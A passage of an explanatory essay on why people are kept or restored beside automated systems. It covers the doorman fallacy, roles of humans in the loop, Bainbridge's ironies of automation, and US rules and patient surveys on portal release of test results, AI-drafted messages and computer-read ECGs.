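# Restoring human roles around automated systems: test results, weather forecasts, autopilots and driverless cars

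## Jobs hold more functions than the task a machine takes over

Software now reads some medical tests, computer models produce the forecasts that weather presenters deliver, autopilots hold airliners on course, and driverless cars carry passengers in some cities. In each of these fields, the machine took over the most visible part of the job. The people who used to do that part also explained results, reassured worried people, noticed when something looked wrong, answered for mistakes and stepped in when equipment broke. Often nobody had written these duties down. Some organisations and regulators have kept a person on to do them. Others have removed the person, and a few of those have later put one back.

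The main task of a job is the visible work that a machine can take over, such as computing a forecast or steering a car. A secondary function is anything else the worker provided while doing that task, such as explanation, reassurance or help in an emergency. Job descriptions and budgets usually include the main task but often omit secondary functions, so an employer may learn what they were only after automating the job.

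### The hotel doorman

The British advertising executive Rory Sutherland popularised the name "doorman fallacy" for this mistake in his 2019 book *Alchemy*. Gediminas Lipnickas, a marketing lecturer at the University of South Australia, retold Sutherland's example in a 2025 article for The Conversation. A business consultant sees a hotel doorman as someone who stands at the entrance, makes small talk and occasionally opens the door. An automatic door does that for less money. But unlike the door, the doorman also hails taxis, helps with security, discourages unwelcome behaviour and gives regular guests personal attention, and his presence raises the hotel's standing in its guests' eyes.

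The doorman example proves little by itself. Lipnickas does not measure what a hotel loses when it removes its doorman, and calling the removal a "fallacy" assumes that the lost functions were worth more than the wage. That may not be true at a budget hotel whose guests arrive by car and check in by phone.

Once a machine has taken over the main task, four things can happen to each secondary function. The hotel can drop it, so that nobody greets the guests. A machine can supply it, as when a camera watches the entrance or an app calls the taxi. The same worker can keep it, as when the door opens by itself and the doorman stays on to welcome people. Or the hotel can bring in someone new, such as a security guard. The outcome can differ for each function, so one doorman's work may be split among all four.

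The first outcome does not always last. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia dismissed 45 customer service staff and introduced an AI voice bot, which it credited with a drastic fall in call volumes. The workers' union challenged the layoffs, and the bank reversed them, admitting that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The fast-food chain Taco Bell also reconsidered the voice AI in its American drive-throughs, and its chief technology officer conceded to the Wall Street Journal that human staff might do better at busy times. This is a less clear example of the doorman problem, because customers complained about glitches in the ordering itself, which is the main task. Lipnickas cites a figure from the software firm Orgvue that up to 55% of companies that replaced employees with AI now acknowledge having moved too quickly. The figure is similarly ambiguous,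 because some of those companies may have lost a secondary function and others may have bought a machine that did the main task badly.

### Nine reasons to have a person there

An organisation that keeps a person beside a machine, or brings one in, may do so for very different reasons. Lawyers and engineers often use one phrase, "human in the loop", for all these cases. It means a person who takes part in an automated system's decisions and can affect the outcome. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, examines how law deals with such people and finds that policymakers rarely state what the person is for. The paper applies the term to anyone involved in a particular decision, including someone who approves every output without looking, because laws regularly put people in that position. It sorts the possible purposes into nine roles, though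 the list is open-ended and one person can fill several roles at once.

The most obvious is the corrective role, in which a person catches and fixes the system's mistakes. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that recipients often did not check, and, when no reply came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all with no person involved. An audit later found an error rate of 93% in these cases and 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. The audit suggests that human review helped but still let many errors through, though this was not a controlled comparison and reviewers may have handled a different mix of cases. Correction can also mean adapting a sensible general answer to one individual.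 Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will adjust the estimate.

A person in a resilience role takes over or stops the system when it fails, like a pilot who takes the controls when the autopilot sends the aircraft into a dive. They may wait years before they are needed, whereas a corrector has outputs to check every day.

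When a company dismisses a worker on a software recommendation, the manager who explains why fills a justificatory role, which means giving reasons for a decision. The worker can then accept the decision or work out how to contest it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. The same study found that the source of the data mattered far more to people than who or what made the decision, so a human explainer may add less legitimacy than the first finding suggests. The explainer may also not understand the system and invent a plausible reason afterwards.

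The dignitary role rests on the idea that people deserve to have another person deal with them when something important is at stake. The standard example is a sentencing judge, whom many would want to keep even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately. The strong form of the argument holds that a human being's presence is itself a mark of respect, while the weaker form requires the person to do something useful, such as listen to facts that the software left out. Both forms have limits, and Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile has no dignitary claim to a human decision about whether to shoot it down.

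In an accountability role, a person answers for the outcome, legally or morally. For example, some medical software presents information but leaves the final decision to a doctor, who is responsible for it. That is fair as long as the doctor has the power, information and time to decide. When the person lacks these, they become what the researcher M.C. Elish named a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers.

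The collision of the American destroyer USS John McCain in August 2017, which killed ten sailors, fits the definition closely. Crootof and colleagues describe it, drawing on reporting by ProPublica. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen pass steering control to one another without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed it was the wrong station. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. ProPublica reported in 2019 that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences, and the Navy went on to commit nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version.

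Three further roles have little to do with better decisions. A stand-in serves as evidence that somebody has done something about the system's risks. For example, an agency might appoint a reviewer after a scandal so that it can point to the reviewer, whether or not any reviewing takes place. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are now stand-ins. A friction role deliberately slows the system down. A financial regulator could require human approval for each trade by a high-frequency trading algorithm, which would take away most of its speed. A "warm body" role preserves a job, whatever the person contributes to the result. A rule that keeps drivers in automated trucks would protect truckers' incomes, but it might also lead to more accidents and more expensive shipping. Supporters of such rules seldom argue for them in these terms, because it is easier to claim that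 the worker is needed to catch errors.

The remaining role is the interface, in which a person links the system to the people who use it. For example, a tax adviser may enter a client's details into specialised software and then explain the result in plain language. Crootof and colleagues treat this role as an edge case. The adviser may suggest alternatives and so shape the outcome, which would put her in the loop. But a doctor who delivers a finding that an algorithm reached alone only reports it, though the patient may assume that the doctor decided, or at least could have decided otherwise.

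### Who appears to decide, and who does

What the person is for is a separate question from whether that assumption is right. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, argued that instead of asking only whether a human is in the loop, we should ask whether a human really influences the decision and whether one appears to. They require more of a human in the loop than Crootof and colleagues do, since the person must have some meaningful discretion over particular cases. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways, each with its own name.

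| | A person really influences the decision | No person really influences it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person appears to** | Manifest humanity: a doctor uses a scan to reach a diagnosis | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk reads out a refusal that he cannot change |
| **No person appears to** | Faux automation: remote workers steer a delivery robot that seems to drive itself | Full automation: a lottery draw |

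A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older technology after losing its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. People can become skeuomorphs too. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of an American motor vehicle office that refuses to register a car because the owner has brought the insurance card on a phone instead of on paper. Because a human clerk delivers the refusal, the owner gets the impression that a good argument might work. Usually the clerk has no authority to bend the rule, so the owner wastes effort arguing.

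Faux automation creates the opposite misunderstanding. Users of a social media site may blame its algorithm for removing a post when a human moderator made the choice, and press for a remedy that would not address the cause. People may also reveal more to what they think is a machine than they would to a person. Customers of Expensify, an app that turns paper receipts into expense reports, were dismayed in 2017 to learn that contract workers had been reading their receipts. Some products create both illusions. Google designed its Duplex assistant to sound human when it called restaurants and hairdressers, but the company admitted in 2019 that human callers started about a quarter of the calls and stepped in at some point in about 15% of those the machine started.

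Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept some gaps between appearance and reality. A human face can make a new system easier to use, and many people want a person to break grave news even if that person had no part in the judgement behind it. They cite an American family's distress in 2019 when a doctor used a hospital robot's video screen to tell a patient that he was dying. A real doctor was speaking, but the relatives felt that a machine had delivered the news. The family objected to how the patient was told, not to the medical judgement.

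If the public decides it wants real human involvement after all, restoring it is difficult. Reversing automation costs money and goes against the interests of the company or agency that chose it. Even people who agree that a human should return will disagree about where in the process to put one, what power to give them, and who it should be.

The kind of power a person has over an automated process matters as much as whether they have any. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who works as a "gate" from one who works as a "switch". The process can't produce a decision without a gate's input, while a switch can interrupt or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a computer acts only once a person approves, the person is a gate, but if it waits a few seconds for a veto and then acts, the person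 is a switch. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for the gate and call the switch a "human on the loop", while Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" for both. A person whose signature is mandatory is a gate however routinely they sign, which is why Baum and Laux insist that position alone does not make oversight effective. The person also needs the ability, information and authority to use that position.

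### What automation leaves for people to do

Engineers were choosing which work to leave to people decades before lawyers took up the subject. In 1951 Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on air navigation and traffic control. According to the report, people would probably have heavy duties in that field for many years, and it was important to choose those duties well. Engineers associate the report with the "Fitts list", a method that compares what people and machines each do better and assigns tasks accordingly. It was nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", though some writers now replace "men" with "humans". A typical modern version gives machines the tasks that require speed, repetition and consistency, and gives people those that require context and improvisation.

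This approach has drawn criticism for decades, although it looks like common sense. Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) summarise the main complaints in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*. The list treats the abilities of people and machines as fixed, but working with a machine changes what people are good at. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide the work. It rests on what critics call the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one human function and leave the rest of the system as it was. As the doorman example shows, a list can also assign only the tasks somebody thought to include, and nobody had included recognising the regular guests.

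Crootof and colleagues describe lawmakers reasoning in the same way. Seeing that a machine handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, lawmakers add a person and expect to get the best of both. Lipnickas ends his article on the doorman with similar advice, to pair AI with human judgement. But the pairing can also combine the faults of both. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but they were responding to mechanical failures with an instrument that showed an open valve as closed and none that measured whether water covered the core.

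In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the jobs left to people tend to go badly. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers who regard human operators as unreliable try to remove them, then leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks, and designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. The operator must usually monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it is not working properly.

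People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator faces what Bainbridge called an impossible task, because the plant installed the computer to make decisions better or faster than he can. He cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and if human judgement was inadequate for the decision, he has no good basis for overruling the computer.

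Taking over from the machine is no easier. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with the fewest possible actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching does not replace it. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has been monitoring and must suddenly act has only minimal information about its current state. The operator also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not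 have.

Her objection to the Fitts list follows from this. Assigning each task to whoever does it better ignores how the person and the computer will work together and what will maintain the person's skill and motivation. By taking away the easy parts of a job, automation can make the hard parts harder. Having to check the computer can even outweigh its help. Bainbridge mentions a study by Arye Ephrath in which performance fell when a computer helped, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Shukla and colleagues read more than 120 articles by user-interface designers and over 1,500 comments on Reddit. They found most of the designers keen on AI for repetitive work, but one similarly objected that having to verify the output cancelled the time saved.

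Bainbridge's five-page paper is an argument based on other people's studies, and the evidence it reports is mixed. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. She concluded that help is most useful when the workload is high. She also expected people to remain part of automated systems, partly because some work would always cost too much to automate. Her other reason was unrelated to how well humans perform: the public would refuse to accept high-risk systems with no human component. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies her idea to the discipline that studies these problems, describing its own reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation as ironic.

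As part of the answer, Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Neither method can prepare them for unforeseen faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to supply intelligence. She thought systems that seldom fail might need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. She saw no useful role for a person in failures that unfold within a few seconds. A process that can fail that quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and she wrote that engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

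## Test results that reach patients before a doctor does

When a doctor orders a blood test, a laboratory analyses the sample and enters the result in the patient's electronic record. For a scan, a radiologist studies the images and writes a report. For a long time, the result went to the doctor who had ordered the test, and the patient waited to hear from them. The doctor read it, chose when to phone, write or arrange an appointment, explained what the finding meant for the patient and proposed what to do next.

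A patient portal, a secure website or app where people see their own medical records, can show a test result as soon as it is final. The portal mainly takes over delivery of the result. Even when a pathologist or radiologist has done the medical work exactly as before, the patient may read their judgement with nobody there to discuss it.

The doctor also provided two broad kinds of care. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley 2023), a philosophy thesis on AI in medicine, quotes John Kelley and colleagues' distinction between cognitive care, which includes sharing medical information and managing expectations, and emotional care, which includes trust, empathy and respect. A doctor who explains a result fills the interface role, and if the news is bad and she takes care over how the patient hears it, she also fills the dignitary role. A well-written web page might do some of the explaining, but it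 is much less clear what could replace the rest of the doctor's care.

Before 2021, each American health system decided which results its portal showed and when. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports that many systems posted laboratory and imaging results but held back those that patients might misread or find distressing, such as HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington's disease and biopsies that suggested cancer. At UVA Health, a hospital system in Virginia, results used to appear on the portal 14 days after they were final, which gave doctors time to call patients first but did not ensure that they did.

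### The federal rule against information blocking

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in the United States in December 2016, prohibits "information blocking", which means interfering with people's lawful access to electronic health information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, issued the detailed regulations, which began to apply to doctors and hospitals on April 5, 2021.

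ONC explains in *FAQ Topics* (2021), a set of official answers to common questions, that the regulations do not require providers to publish results unasked but do require them to respond promptly when a patient requests them. If a patient logs in to a portal and does not find a result that the hospital already has, even a short delay may therefore count as information blocking. A general policy of holding laboratory results so that a doctor can review them or tell the patient personally may also count, and ONC says the exception for preventing harm does not cover such a policy. Since a hospital cannot predict when each patient will log in, the simplest way to comply is to release nearly everything immediately, and many hospitals now do so.

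ONC judges each case on its facts, including what the provider intended, and doctors keep some discretion over individual results. UVA Health advised its staff they could stop a release that might cause harm if they documented the reason. AMGA, a trade group for medical practices, considers this discretion far too narrow. TechTarget's *Should cancer diagnoses come from the patient portal?* quotes AMGA's letter of October 2025, which asked the agency to drop its policy that a delay of a few hours is interference unless there is an immediate threat of physical harm. The letter called the emotional harm of learning a devastating diagnosis alone "real, profound", and asked for regulations to recognise it.

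An older federal privacy rule, under the HIPAA law, gave providers up to 30 days to answer a request for records. Fox Rothschild's *New HIPAA Privacy Rule Halves Response Time For Patient Records Requests* (2026) reports that a rule published in November 2026 cuts this to 15 days, with compliance due by July 2027. Hospitals cannot use either limit to delay results that another law requires them to release immediately, because the shorter deadline takes precedence.

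In Baum and Laux's terms, the doctor had been a gate, because patients could not see a result until the doctor acted. Immediate release removed that gate. Doctors can still phone, but the patient may have already read the report and spent an evening searching the internet.

### State laws that hold some results back

ONC's guidance leaves one opening for a general delay. Under the guidance, waiting to comply with state law is unlikely to count as interference, provided the wait is no longer than necessary. In 2022 Kentucky and California passed laws that require a delay, and Texas followed in 2025.

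| | Results covered | When the portal may show them | Who can speed this up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kentucky** | Pathology and radiology reports with a reasonable likelihood of showing cancer; tests that could reveal genetic markers | 72 hours after the result is final | The healthcare provider |
| **California** | Positive HIV tests; signs of hepatitis infection; drug abuse; scans and tissue tests that reveal new or recurrent cancer | After a professional has discussed the result aloud with the patient and thinks posting appropriate, and the patient has asked for it | Nobody, but there is no fixed waiting period |
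| **Texas** | Much the same as Kentucky | The third day after the result is final | Nobody |

These laws restore the doctor's role to different degrees. Under the California statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the portal cannot show covered results until the doctor and patient have talked. The Kentucky Legislature's *Laboratory tests -- Disclosure -- Exceptions* (2022) sets a waiting period that the provider can shorten but not extend. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 922* (2025) sets only a waiting period.

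Neither Kentucky nor Texas requires anyone to speak to the patient during the delay. The sponsor of the Texas bill argued, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis S.B. 922*, that patients who learn of cancer by "impersonal electronic means" suffer more stress and confusion than those who hear it from their physician. But if the physician is on holiday, the Texas patient still gets the result electronically, three days later. Physicians may phone within the hour, because the Texas law restricts only electronic disclosure. It also exempts anyone who breaks it from legal liability and professional discipline, so hospitals risk little by ignoring it. The value of the delay depends on how many doctors use it to talk to their patients.

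How a law defines a sensitive result also affects whether a delay gives the result away. California's cancer provision depends on what the scan or tissue test found, so a patient whose routine results always appear within a day could guess why this one has not. Kentucky and Texas avoid much of this problem by covering reports that are likely to show cancer, whether or not they do. As a result, people with harmless lumps also wait three days for good news.

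### What patients say they want

Steitz and colleagues surveyed patients and caregivers at four academic medical centres in California, Colorado, Texas and Tennessee in May 2022. They contacted 43,380 people who had opened test results on a portal during the first year of the federal rules, and 8,139 (18.8%) answered. Of those who gave a preference, 95.7% wanted to keep receiving results as soon as they were available, even if their doctor had not yet looked at them. Among people who had received an abnormal result, the share was 95.3%.

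After viewing their results, 5.0% of people with normal results felt more worried, compared with 16.5% of people whose results were not normal or who did not know whether they were. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age, other illnesses and type of test, and estimated that the odds of greater worry were 2.7 times as high in the second group, with a 99% confidence interval from about 2.0 to 3.7. About 46% of people who saw a result before a clinician contacted them felt less worried afterwards.

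The portal cannot be blamed for all of the extra worry, because bad news is upsetting however it arrives. Steitz and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar worry among women who heard about abnormal results by phone or in person. Their own survey had no comparison group that heard from a doctor first, so it cannot show how much worry a conversation would have prevented.

The survey also left out people who do not use portals. Its respondents had a median age of 64, about 85% were White, and more than a third had a master's degree or doctorate. Three of the four centres recruited from lists of people who had already agreed to take part in research. People who like reading their own results were probably more inclined to answer, and those who had just read a terrible one may have been less so. Most of the results were blood tests, and someone who wants to see a cholesterol reading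 at once may not have thought about how she would want to learn that she has cancer.

*Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) analysed a nationally representative 2024 government survey of American adults, using the answers of 6,045 people who had recently had tests. ONC staff were part of the research team, so the agency was partly studying the effects of its own rules. About 58% of patients had seen results on a portal before hearing from their doctor or other healthcare provider. The figure was 71% among college graduates and 31% among people who had not finished high school, so immediate release gives far fewer of the least educated patients early access to their results.

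Of the patients who looked at their results first, 66% said they understood the results, and what they meant for their care, well or very well. Of people who had been to a healthcare appointment, 89% said their clinicians usually or always explained things clearly. The 23-point gap is only suggestive, because the two questions used different scales, and one was about test results while the other was about appointments in general. Among patients most confident with technology, 77% said they understood their results, against 53% of the least confident. Education made no clear difference to understanding among people who had looked. TechTarget's *Does low health literacy dampen the 21st Century Cures Act's impact?* describes a survey of nearly 5,000 patients in which those who had experienced discrimination in medical settings were less likely to understand their results.

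Cancer patients give a different answer from patients in general. When researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas asked more than 2,400 people with cancer how they would like to receive a cancer diagnosis in future, 75% wanted to hear from a clinician, according to TechTarget. Similarly, the American Medical Association, a doctors' organisation with an interest in the answer, reports in *States move to give patients more control over test results* that 65% of 1,000 patients wanted to speak to their physician before receiving life-changing results.

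These figures don't contradict the 96% in the earlier survey, because the questions were different. People can want to keep fast access to results in general and still want a doctor to tell them they have cancer. People also seem to prefer whatever they have already experienced. Most of the cancer patients had first heard from a clinician and wanted that again, but among those who had learned from a portal, 54% would choose the portal again and 42% a doctor. The same preference may have raised the approval rate in the survey by Steitz and colleagues, since everyone in it was already receiving results online.

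### Questions that arrive after the result

Doctors also worried that patients would flood them with questions. Steitz and colleagues cite a 2021 study, also led by Steitz, that compared patients' behaviour before and after immediate release began. Afterwards, patients viewed four times as many results before a clinician had counselled them, and they sent about twice as many messages within six hours of viewing a result. *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement* (Pillemer, Price and colleagues, 2016) also linked direct release at one large health system to more use of care.

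In Medical Economics' *patients like immediate access to medical test results*, however, Steitz said that messages did not appear to have increased as much as expected. UVA Health also reported no big increase in calls, but that was an early remark by a member of its own project team about sharing doctors' notes, when patients were opening only about 7% of them. These reports and the doubling may both be right, because a count of messages in the first six hours can double from a low starting point, and some of those messages may be questions that patients would otherwise have asked at their next appointment.

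Either way, patients still need their results explained. Now they often read the result first and then contact the doctor, who answers. In the survey by Steitz and colleagues, about 87% of respondents said a clinician had contacted them about their result at some point, most often by portal message. When asked where they had gone for more information, 40% named an internet search. Richwine and colleagues conclude from the rise in messages that immediate access may increase the need for clinicians to interpret results.

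### The doctor on the robot's screen

The dignitary role is harder to move to a later message, as the 2019 case of the dying patient and the video robot in a California hospital helps show. The doctor was speaking live, so the patient and his relatives could in principle ask questions and get answers. On paper, this kept more of the doctor's old functions than a portal does, since a portal gives no answers, but the family still objected.

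The family wanted a doctor in the room, and it wasn't enough for them that a person had made the judgement and even chosen the words. This fits the strong form of the dignitary argument, which rests on presence alone. But one family's complaint can't show how much the screen mattered compared with other aspects of the conversation, such as whether they were expecting the news or knew the doctor.

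Other patients have different preferences. Of the cancer patients at UT Southwestern, 48% wanted to hear a diagnosis in person and a further 27% would accept a remote appointment. A Canadian hospital patient in *What are you afraid of?*, a study of conversations about serious illness, wanted results to appear online only after a doctor had talked to them. The patient said the news would still be frightening, but "at least I've spoken to somebody". A phone call might have been enough for this patient. It may also matter whether the patient chose the arrangement, since someone who books a video appointment knows what to expect.

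California's present law would not have prevented the conversation in which the doctor appeared on a robot's screen, because it accepts a discussion "in person, by telephone, or by any other means of oral communication". Even the strictest of the three state laws therefore requires only that a doctor speak with the patient, and lets the doctor decide whether to do so in person.

### Explanations drafted by software

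Hospitals can also reduce the work of explaining results by having a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, draft a plain-language message for the doctor to edit and send. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, name UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care among the first organisations to use such models to answer patients' messages. They also mention a joint project by Microsoft and Epic, which makes the portal at all four hospitals in the survey by Steitz and colleagues.

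In principle the doctor is back in control, since no draft goes out until she approves it. But she faces the difficulty that Bainbridge described for plant operators, who had to make decisions and check the computer as well. To know whether a draft is right, the doctor must look at the result, recall the patient's history and work out what she would have said, so the software saves her only the typing. If she skips those steps, the message still carries her name, and the patient wrongly believes that she has considered the case.

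Shekar and colleagues tested how well the public can judge medical answers written by AI. They had a language model answer 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients. The questions covered six areas of medicine, including tests and diagnosis. Four physicians rated the answers, and 56% met the researchers' standard for high accuracy. The study used one model, from 2024 or earlier, to answer questions from strangers, so this figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of a current tool that can see the patient's record.

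In one experiment, 98 people read a mixture of doctors' answers and AI answers and guessed who had written each one. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. They also found the AI answers easier to understand than the doctors'. In another experiment, people who did not know the source rated accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than doctors' answers, and rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

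If readers cannot detect a bad explanation, the doctor who checks it is the only safeguard. In these experiments, no doctor edited the AI answers before people read them. A hospital could measure how closely its doctors check by saving every draft with the message finally sent. It would then know how often doctors change a draft's meaning, change only its tone, or send it untouched. Sending a draft untouched is not necessarily careless, since a good draft needs no editing, so the hospital could also have other doctors check a sample of those messages for errors.

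Shekar and colleagues also found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. Experts had a similar bias, and rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source. This suggests that patients would trust a message less if they were told that AI had written it, although the participants were judging answers to other people's questions, not messages from their own doctors. A hospital therefore has some reason to leave the software out of the signature. If the doctor really has checked the message, it would be more honest to state in the signature that software drafted it and that the doctor reviewed it and takes responsibility for it.

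There is a larger disagreement about what doctors will do with any time they save. The American cardiologist Eric Topol expects AI to take over routine work and so give doctors more time for their patients. In his thesis, Hatherley replies that medical AI is more likely to weaken trust, empathy and communication between doctors and patients. His argument is philosophical, and he does not measure the effect. For test results, how doctors use the time may depend more on the hospital's schedule than on the software. A doctor who saves ten minutes on writing about normal blood counts could use them to phone a patient about a bad biopsy, or could be given another appointment.

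### Combining a right to know with a prepared conversation

One argument for immediate release is that it gives the patient more control over a result that concerns her own body. She can choose where to read it and who should be with her, then arrive at the appointment with questions. Waiting is also unpleasant, particularly for the majority whose news turns out to be good. Another argument is safety. About 13% of respondents in the survey by Steitz and colleagues said that no clinician ever contacted them about their result. Many of those results were probably normal, but without immediate release those patients would have had to trust that silence meant good news.

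The argument for having doctors deliver results in a prepared conversation depends on the minority of results that change a patient's life. TechTarget reports that 59% of the UT Southwestern patients who first learned of their cancer through the portal were alone at the time. Pathology reports are written for other doctors, so a frightened patient may mistake a treatable cancer for a fatal one. A doctor could explain the diagnosis and the available treatment in the same conversation.

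Much of this conflict comes from applying a single rule to everyone, so an obvious remedy is to ask each patient what they prefer. Under ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2022), a provider who delays a result because the individual patient requested it is unlikely to be blocking information. The patient and provider can agree on a fixed period, such as three days, or on a condition, such as the doctor reviewing the result first, and the delay must match what they agreed. A pre-ticked request for delay on every admission form would probably amount to the general policy that ONC objects to.

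In the national survey, 28% of patients said they could decide whether to receive results before their provider discussed them, 53% said they could not, and 19% did not know. People with a recent cancer diagnosis were no more likely to have this option than anyone else, although they may need it most. Richwine and colleagues say, from their own experience, that most portal software has no routine setting for the timing of particular results unless a hospital pays for custom work.

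A Dutch hospital let patients choose on its portal when to receive each type of result, as described by Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues (2023) in *Patients’ choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*. Practice in the Netherlands ranged from immediate release to a 28-day delay or no release at all. According to a 2026 systematic review, *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, most of the Dutch portal users chose a one-day delay for laboratory results. In the American survey, support for immediate release was nearly unanimous, which suggests that people answer differently when they can pick from a range. Some Dutch users later shortened the delay because they valued openness and wanted time to prepare for appointments. Others lengthened it because they found the information hard to understand. People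 do not always know in advance what will suit them, so a choice made at the first appointment should be easy to change.

Hospitals can also keep releasing results immediately but change the alerts. A patient who gets a text about a new result may open it on the bus, but without alerts she would see it when she decides to look. Federal rules let patients choose whether to receive these messages. Steitz and colleagues suggest releasing results only during working hours, so that someone is available to answer questions, but a general policy of holding evening results until morning might count as interference. Releasing the result immediately and delaying only the alert until morning would carry less legal risk.

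A doctor who orders a biopsy can explain in advance what it might show, what each outcome would lead to, and that the report may appear online before she has read it. The evidence that this helps is limited. About 92% of respondents to the survey by Steitz and colleagues said that someone had explained the reason for their test beforehand. These people were less worried at two of the four hospitals, but the combined estimate was too uncertain to show an effect. They had also been told why the test was ordered, which is much less than being told what to expect from it.

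A portal can show some explanation beside the result. *Patients’ Attitudes Toward an Online Patient Portal for Communicating Laboratory Test Results* describes a portal that the Dutch laboratory Saltro launched in 2015, with explanations adapted to the patient's age and sex. A family doctor, a clinical chemist and a communication specialist wrote the texts. Doctors return to the interface role by helping to write explanations once, in advance, for thousands of patients, and this needs no AI. But the text cannot take account of a patient's other illnesses, and it would be a cold way to learn of cancer. One patient in the Canadian study suggested adding a notice to distressing results saying that a physician would be in touch to explain them.

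Such a notice is useful only if the physician then calls. TechTarget's account of the UT Southwestern research includes the suggestion that doctors set a time to discuss the results. On the day it orders a biopsy, a clinic could book an appointment for soon after the report is due, in person or by video as the patient prefers. The patient could then read the results in the portal before the appointment or wait to read them with the doctor.

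## Doctors who sign off tests a machine has read

A biopsy report on a patient portal normally contains a pathologist's judgement. For some other tests, software now gives the first interpretation, and occasionally the only one. In many hospitals, a computer interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, before a doctor rereads and signs them. Some clinics screen people with diabetes for eye disease using software whose readings no specialist checks. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, a software score determined whether one radiologist or two examined each woman's X-rays.

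| | Computer-read ECG | Autonomous eye screening | Breast screening in the Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reads the test** | Software, then a doctor | Software alone | Software, then one or two radiologists |
| **Who can overrule the reading** | The doctor who signs | Nobody at the clinic, though an eye specialist examines patients who attend a referral | The radiologists |
| **Who tells the patient** | The doctor or nurse treating them | Clinic staff, often at the same visit | The screening programme |
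| **Who answers for a wrong reading** | Mainly the doctor who signs | The manufacturer, by contract | Mainly the radiologists |

One person may fill several of these roles or only one. The cardiologist who signs an ECG may never meet the patient, and the nurse who reports an eye result may not know how to read a photograph of the retina.

### The computer's reading of an ECG

An ECG machine records the heart's signals through electrodes on the skin, usually for about ten seconds. Software filters out some of the interference, finds each heartbeat, and measures the height, length and spacing of its waves. It compares these measurements with set criteria and prints a statement such as "atrial fibrillation" or "normal ECG" on the tracing. The statement is provisional until a doctor has checked the tracing, corrected the wording if necessary and signed it.

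Software can measure the waves on a heart tracing more easily than it can identify the rhythm. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating properly, which can lead to a stroke. On the tracing, the beats are irregular and lack the small wave that normally comes before each one. A patient's tremor or a loose electrode can hide those waves, and a few extra beats can make a healthy rhythm irregular, so the software may report fibrillation when there is none. Interference can also look like the missing waves and make real fibrillation appear normal.

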